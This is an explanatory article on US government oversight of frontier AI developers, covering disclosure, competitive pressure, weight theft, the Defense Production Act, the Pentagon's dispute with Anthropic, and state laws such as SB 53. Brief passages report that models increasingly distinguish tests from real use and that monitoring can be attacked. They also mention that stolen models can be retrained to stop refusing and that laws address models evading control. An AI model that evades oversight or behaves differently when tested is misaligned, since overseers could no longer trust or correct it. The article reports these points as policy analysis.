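# Government involvement in a lightly regulated AI industry: visibility into companies, limits on dangerous competition and security against theft

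## What governments want from private AI developers, and why

A handful of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of the leading ones are American, and the United States has few binding rules on how they train, test, secure and release their models. Governments want to see what these companies are building, keep competition from pushing them to move dangerously fast, and stop rivals and criminals from stealing their work. Critics doubt that officials can do any of this well, and some fear how officials would use the power.

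### The companies and their models

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also work on frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Cost keeps the group small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

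Most of that money goes into producing the model's weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's architecture (how the numbers are combined) can run the model without paying to train it.

Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers, a practice called internal deployment. The internal version can differ substantially from the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies may have commercial reasons to never release their best models.

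Pre-release access means letting a government, or partners it helps to choose, test a model before its public release. In the United States the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers take part voluntarily, and they frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block.

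American disputes over the government's role in AI often involve preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption matters because several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not.

### Visibility

The argument for visibility is that outsiders know only what a developer chooses to tell them about what data it trained on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. Independent researchers cannot repeat the work to check it because it costs too much.

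*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that developers learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse. Small businesses and local governments are the worst placed to catch up. The standard example is Anthropic's model Mythos. In April 2026 the company held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could take precautions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

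Much of the harm from an AI system falls on people who are neither its maker nor its customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as an ordinary market failure, in which a company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. The public has a stronger motive to prevent such harm but lacks the information that companies have.

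Waiting and watching, as governments do with many products, works poorly for AI models that companies use only internally. A product on the market generates user complaints, press coverage and independent research, while an internal model generates nothing that outsiders can observe. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need information to oversee these systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

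*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that officials might ask for, including scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. It also gives an example that suggests outside scrutiny helps. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

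Disclosure also carries risks, according to the same paper. Details of safeguards could help an attacker get round them. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could prompt its rivals to do the same, which would speed up the race that governments want to slow. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and auditors in confidence. That seems sensible, although it leaves the public relying on officials to say what they have learned. In June 2026 a letter from Senator Budd's office cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

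### Competition

Suppose two companies are finishing comparable models, and each would like three more months of testing. If both wait, neither loses out, but if only one waits, its rival takes the customers. Each therefore has a reason to release now, whatever it expects the other to do, and both test less than they wanted. Economists call this a collective-action problem (a formal model of it appears later, with the July 2026 call to slow AI development). Countries can face the same problem if each believes its rivals will not take similar precautions.

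The companies' own safety policies are the best evidence that the competitive pressure is real. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI made a milder change a year earlier. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without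 comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a strong incentive to blame its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Competition also does not always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination between firms and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage safety. Still, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators.

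The argument for government involvement is that a government can bind all developers at once, so that none loses ground by being careful. A voluntary code cannot do this, because nobody enforces it and it is only as strong as its least careful member. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes this case for common standards backed by penalties. A national rule, however, binds only the companies within its reach.

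### Security

A thief who breaks in and copies a frontier model's weights gets something that cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer may not notice the theft right away, because the original weights are still there.

If a model is stolen, the loss of its safeguards is a bigger worry than the loss of money. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters and monitoring around them on their own servers. A thief can run the model elsewhere without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights deliberately, have safeguards that are easier to remove. People can also use them where nobody is monitoring, and no one can recall them once they are released. A stolen model would be in much the same position, and it might be one that its developer had judged too dangerous to release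 at all.

Theft can therefore undo safety work that a company has done well. Anthropic's policy treats it as a separate route to catastrophe. For models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, the company recommends that the whole industry adopt defences strong enough to hold off well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It also says that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Both earlier arguments for government involvement apply here, because the company bears only part of the harm and strong security takes money and time that a rival may not spend. Another reason is that some of the likely thieves are foreign intelligence services, which private firms do not normally have to defend against without help.

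Visibility can conflict with security, because a government that collects details of many companies' models creates a new target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this risk.

### The case against government involvement

Many of the critics accept that the dangers are real but doubt that officials can judge them. AI models still make things up, and developers can neither predict nor eliminate these failures even with full access to their own systems, so these critics question how a government office could certify a model as safe. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, concludes that such a certificate would give at most a false sense of security. There is some scientific support for this view. Performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict what a model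 will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

A lack of money makes the problem worse. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the office to do more, considers too little for its tasks. In the summer of 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising its funding to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. Even the expertise the government has may not count for much in its decisions. In June 2026 the government forced two Anthropic models offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), CAISI seems to have tested the model in dispute only days earlier, with little influence on the decision. These problems are a strong argument against requiring officials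 to approve models, but a weaker one against giving them visibility into companies, since officials who know too little have more reason to request information.

Large firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Reviews and paperwork are expensive, and OpenAI or Anthropic can absorb the cost far more easily than a startup. David Sacks, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI, accused those who warn of AI's dangers of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (2026) sets that charge beside the administration's later turn to pre-release review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticizes that turn from a very different perspective but on similar grounds, arguing that rules which a few leading companies write with the White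 House will entrench those companies and keep newcomers out.

An official with the power to hold back AI models can also use it against political enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful system before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or who blocks one company's release while approving that of a competitor his family has invested in. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the danger of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create speech. The James Madison Institute argues that good intentions are no protection, because a later administration inherits the same power.

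Some of these writers still want the government to have a role. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. An article in Lawfare adds that a government without a settled role will get access anyway, through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. If that is right, as events in 2026 suggest, the fear of abuse is at least as strong a reason for written rules as for no rules.

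Finally, delay can do harm even when a review finds nothing wrong. Users wait for a better tool, and foreign competitors gain time. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could hand Chinese companies a victory. An essay in the Washington Examiner argues that stricter rules would have been disastrous in the early days of the internet, when no regulator foresaw online shopping on today's scale. But waiting to regulate is also risky. Models improve from month to month and major laws take years, so a legislature that waits for firm evidence may not get it until an accident happens.

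### What "lightly regulated" has meant in the United States

- **20 January 2025:** President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws, after attempts in Congress to limit them fail, as the Workplace Privacy Report recounts. It provides for a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).
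- **1 January 2026:** Several major state laws take effect regardless, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* (2026) notes.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs an order that asks developers for voluntary pre-release access.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models.
- **August 2026:** The administration reportedly completes the voluntary framework and declines to publish it.

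Statutes regulate the AI industry lightly, but the government is more involved in it than the term "lightly regulated" suggests. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company under few published standards.

### Degrees of involvement

The lightest form of government involvement is to require developers to tell the public how they manage risk, and to rely on critics, journalists and customers to hold them to account. These disclosures leave out trade secrets and security details, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

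Confidential reports can reveal more than public ones, because companies can tell officials things they would not tell rivals. California, for example, requires developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper observe that officials receive these summaries without the underlying test data, and that no independent body verifies them.

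Audits are meant to fill that gap by having an outsider check the developer's account. A draft bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would require audits by designated "Independent Verification Organizations". According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), the bill would also preempt state laws for three years. American finance and electricity use a variant in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules while a federal agency supervises it.

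The government can also test models itself, but proposals differ on whether it should be able to block a model that fails. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) contrasts two of them. OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator with no power to block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment. If a company needs government approval before it can release a model, the arrangement is licensing. Licensing is "de facto" when no law requires approval but companies behave as if one did, and the Center for American Progress believes that the United States reached that point in the summer of 2026.

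The most extensive form of government involvement is public ownership, in which the state takes over a developer or builds frontier models itself. As owner, the state could inspect everything and order a halt, which would solve most of the problems with visibility and domestic competition. Countries would still race each other, and officials whom critics already distrust would control the models directly.

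## The Defense Production Act: the 2023 reporting duty and the 2026 Pentagon dispute

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War law that gives the American president broad powers over private industry for national defence. In 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, a duty that lasted about a year. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a much stronger part of the Act to make Anthropic supply its model, Claude, on the military's terms. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth instead used other laws to shut the company out of military work.

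### What the Act lets a president do

The Act of 1950 had seven parts, called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages. Titles I, III and VII survive. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production, and has played no part in the disputes over AI.

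Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president collect information from companies by regulation or subpoena when he considers it necessary to carry out the Act. The Commerce Department exercises this power for him, mostly by surveying industries that matter to defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Institute for Law & AI, found that the department had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994.

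Title I goes much further. Its priority power lets the government move its order to the front of a supplier's queue, and agencies use this power regularly. An AI company would have to serve the government first, but with the same product that everyone else gets. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents have hardly used allocation since, so courts have had little occasion to decide its limits.

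### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security. The requirement provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training, when the model's abilities are still unknown.

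A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It had to report who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The dangers listed in the order included help with biological weapons, the discovery of exploitable software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

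These reports gave the government visibility into both safety and security but no control, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, described a survey that required companies to tell her department every time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. When Bullock and colleagues finished their study in July 2024, the department had not published a rule or any details of what it was asking.

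The department proposed a rule that September. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell it whether, within the next six months, the company planned to start a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a large enough computing cluster. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover 15 companies at most. The main improvement was that the government would have learned of the largest training runs before they began.

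The rule never became final. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. Because the department kept the reports confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether anything in them ever changed an official's mind.

### Whether Biden stretched the Act

Republican officials, libertarian writers and some industry lobbyists had objected to the reporting duty from the start, and 20 states put their objections to the government in writing. Mehra (2025) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. The Act's statement of policy is about ensuring that industry can produce what national defence needs. Past presidents mostly used the Act to address shortages of physical goods, such as military supplies under Truman and ventilators under Trump. Biden's order did not try to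 increase the supply of anything, and it justified its demands partly by social harms such as fraud and discrimination, and by dangers that had not yet appeared. Mehra thinks Trump also overstepped when he used the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, as did Biden when he used it to speed up baby formula production.

Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the reporting duty legally dubious. Section 705 covers information, so the reports did not have to produce any goods. Even Mehra grants that Biden could plausibly rely on the section, because it covers whatever information the president, "in his discretion", thinks necessary to administer the Act.

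The wording of section 705 seems to support Biden's order, but past practice supports it less. Earlier surveys under the section were usually one-off studies of an industry, whereas his order demanded reports "on an ongoing basis", which looked more like permanent regulation. No court ever settled whether the Act authorised the order. If the Act is still in force, a future president could order the reports again under the same section, and objectors could then challenge that order in court.

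### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

The second dispute began with the Pentagon's contract for Claude. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, originally accepted these terms, but in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

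Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He warned that he could otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Both sides' positions were understandable. The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support, perhaps in the middle of one. Anthropic did not want to supply a model for uses it considered dangerous, in an area where Congress had written few rules. Competition made Anthropic's position harder to maintain, because a company that insists on a limit its rivals have dropped can lose the customer without preventing the use. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for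 classified work too.

### Whether Title I could have forced Anthropic

Hegseth never specified what a formal order would require. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed two possibilities. The government might demand the existing Claude without the contractual prohibitions, or it might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop resisting the prohibited uses.

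An important unresolved question is whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply something it does not already make. Some federal agencies have long assumed that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has argued that Congress would have needed to grant this power clearly, and did not. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also become wary of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

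The dispute over the milder demand is therefore about what counts as the product. The government would say that Claude without the prohibitions is the same model, with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic would say that the prohibitions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because they ordinarily let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government on this demand.

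Forced retraining would have been much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, although the government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one such case, a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute, which only fills gaps in court procedure. Retraining would also have raised the question, which no court has answered, of whether choosing how a model behaves is speech that the government cannot compel.

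An order could have worked even if it would not have survived a lawsuit. Disobeying an order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest while asking a court to suspend it, and many would give in before that. Here the threat failed, and Hegseth did not test the theory.

Republicans had called Biden's 2023 reporting duty an overreach, but in 2026 a Republican administration threatened to use the Act's strongest powers. Biden had wanted to know whether developers were being careful enough, while Hegseth wanted a developer to remove restrictions it had adopted out of caution.

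### The supply-chain designations

Between 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which later ruled against both men. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

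As Rozenshtein had already noticed, the designation is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because an order under the Defense Production Act would have made sense only if the military could not do without Claude, and the designation makes sense only if Claude was too risky to keep.

Hegseth used two statutes, so two courts became involved. According to Anthropic's May 2026 appeal brief, one designation, which Anthropic challenged in San Francisco, was under section 3252 of the military code. The other was under section 4713 of the procurement code, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Challenges under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 refers to the risk of sabotage by "an adversary", while section 4713 refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company.

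The government was unwilling to defend the full scope of the original ban. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. They said a contractor could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military national security system. These concessions applied only to the section 3252 designation, but they weaken the claim that the company itself was dangerous.

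### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation in late March, while the case went on. In her injunction, she called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). An appeals panel in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation.

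Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set the designation aside. In her order, she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Anthropic claimed in the lawsuit that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, according to the journalist Rachel Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On that view, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for its opinions. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

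Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end a judge's review by invoking "national security", but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

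### The appeals ruling in Washington

That concern mattered more in the other case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it and Judge Henderson dissented. The opinion's central finding was that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further integration of Claude into its systems created a risk covered by the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

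Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply not buy a product that failed to meet its needs. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports his argument that the law required Hegseth to try something less intrusive before using a label typically reserved for companies from hostile countries. But if the Pentagon merely stopped buying Claude, its contractors could still build the model into systems they make for the military, and the majority's finding covers contractors as well. The Pentagon may not have needed this statute to stop them, though, since it could have written the exclusion into its contracts. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the law as rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary procurement channels that were available.

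On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. The point about motive seems more important for other developers, because every company that updates a model can influence it. If that ability is enough to establish a risk, the Pentagon could make the same finding about any of Anthropic's competitors.

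The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though a different court has thrown out the parallel designation.

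### What other old laws can reach

Both administrations acted without asking Congress for new powers. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues examined which existing laws could help the government track or license the hardware used for AI, the creation of frontier models, and their release. The table lists the laws most relevant here and how likely the researchers thought each was to be used.

| Existing law | What it allows | Estimate in July 2024 |
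|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Collecting information from industry | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for government contracts; allocation of resources | Reasonably likely |
| Export Administration Regulations | Licences for some exports, including software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic sanctions during a declared emergency | Already in use; may go further |
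| Conditions on federal funding | Rules that contractors, and perhaps grant recipients, must follow | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers | Action against unfair or deceptive practices; industry studies | Possible for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency | Unlikely |

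They also considered more remote possibilities, such as the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data and the laws against biological weapons. They included copyright law because it might restrict how companies train language models.

They concluded that old laws could not support a full system of oversight. Each statute covers only part of the problem, with limits that Congress wrote for other purposes. Section 705 lets the government require a report but not stop a release. Export law lets it restrict who receives a model, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026, but that law is aimed at transfers to foreigners. Funding conditions apply only to companies that want government money.

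The survey's estimates have held up well. Within two years an administration had threatened to use Title I and had applied export controls to a frontier developer. But the survey's list, which deliberately includes some far-fetched options, has neither of the supply-chain laws that Hegseth used. The survey was about ways to oversee dangerous models, and those laws do little to help with that. They let an official exclude a supplier without setting any standard that other developers could follow, and they give the government no information about what a company is building.

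### The Act's expiry date

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress periodically renews it. It lapsed for most of a year in 1990–91, and again in October and November 2025. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress extended the Act before it could lapse. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed a stopgap spending law in early September, after both chambers passed it by wide margins. Section 2004 of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the Act's expiry from September to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the Act.

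If Congress does not renew the Act by the new date, both powers in this section would expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that do not expire, and neither the main Title I power nor section 705 is among them. The provision that allows voluntary agreements between companies would remain in force.

A longer renewal could also narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would let a president use the main Title I power only to deal with a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.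 It would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000.

A disagreement over contract terms would not meet that test on its own. But presidents declare national emergencies easily, and dozens are in force at any time, so a determined administration could probably find or declare one that fits.

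## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell state officials about serious incidents. California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Trump ended the federal reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws lets officials stop a company from training or releasing a model. The Trump administration still wants a federal law to override state AI rules.

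### How the laws came about

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53, which followed from that report, as much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noticed the same change in other states, where lawmakers' interest shifted away from making developers liable for harm and toward making them disclose what they do.

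New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace all of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that takes much of its wording from California's but keeps several of the legislature's provisions. The technology industry had pressed for changes, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026.

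Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It resembles the other two but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The total includes any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the main fines don't apply to them.

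These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Many small harms from separate incidents don't add up to a catastrophic risk.

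The computing threshold is easy to apply but may exclude the wrong models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden relatively harmless models. The Carnegie Endowment worried that a threshold can miss smaller models that become dangerous through more efficient training. A developer that built a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under these state laws for that model, whatever it could do. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

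The table shows the main differences, based on the text of California's act in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
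| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing that names the company's main owners | None | Every two years | Every year |
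| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside testers, how it responds to incidents and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

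The laws also require the company to follow its framework, and the state attorney general can sue for a fine if it does not. This is their most important change, because a company could once ignore its own safety policy. The company can still rewrite the policy. If Anthropic's pledge to pause development had been in such a framework, the company could still have dropped it, as it did in February 2026, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

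The effect on competition is therefore limited. Much of SB 53 requires practices that the major companies already claim to follow, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as levelling the playing field. But each company largely sets its own standard, and those that promise more face greater legal risk, so cautious lawyers might make the promises vaguer. New York's law discourages this slightly by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

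### Confidential summaries of internal use

Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Their frameworks must explain how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to see them. For models that are never released to the public, the summaries may be the only information that any state official regularly receives.

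Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable" schedule. New York and Illinois require officials to approve that schedule, while California gives its officials no explicit right to reject it. The laws do not prescribe any particular tests, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. Nor do they require advance notice of training runs, which the federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required. A company could use a new model internally for weeks before the next summary was due.

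It is also unclear whether California officials can share the summaries with the federal government. SB 53 explicitly lets them share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it does not mention the summaries. New York's law explicitly allows its office to share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies. California's omission could matter if a summary described a model's skill with biological weapons, because a state emergency office may need federal experts to assess that skill.

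### Whistleblowers and audits

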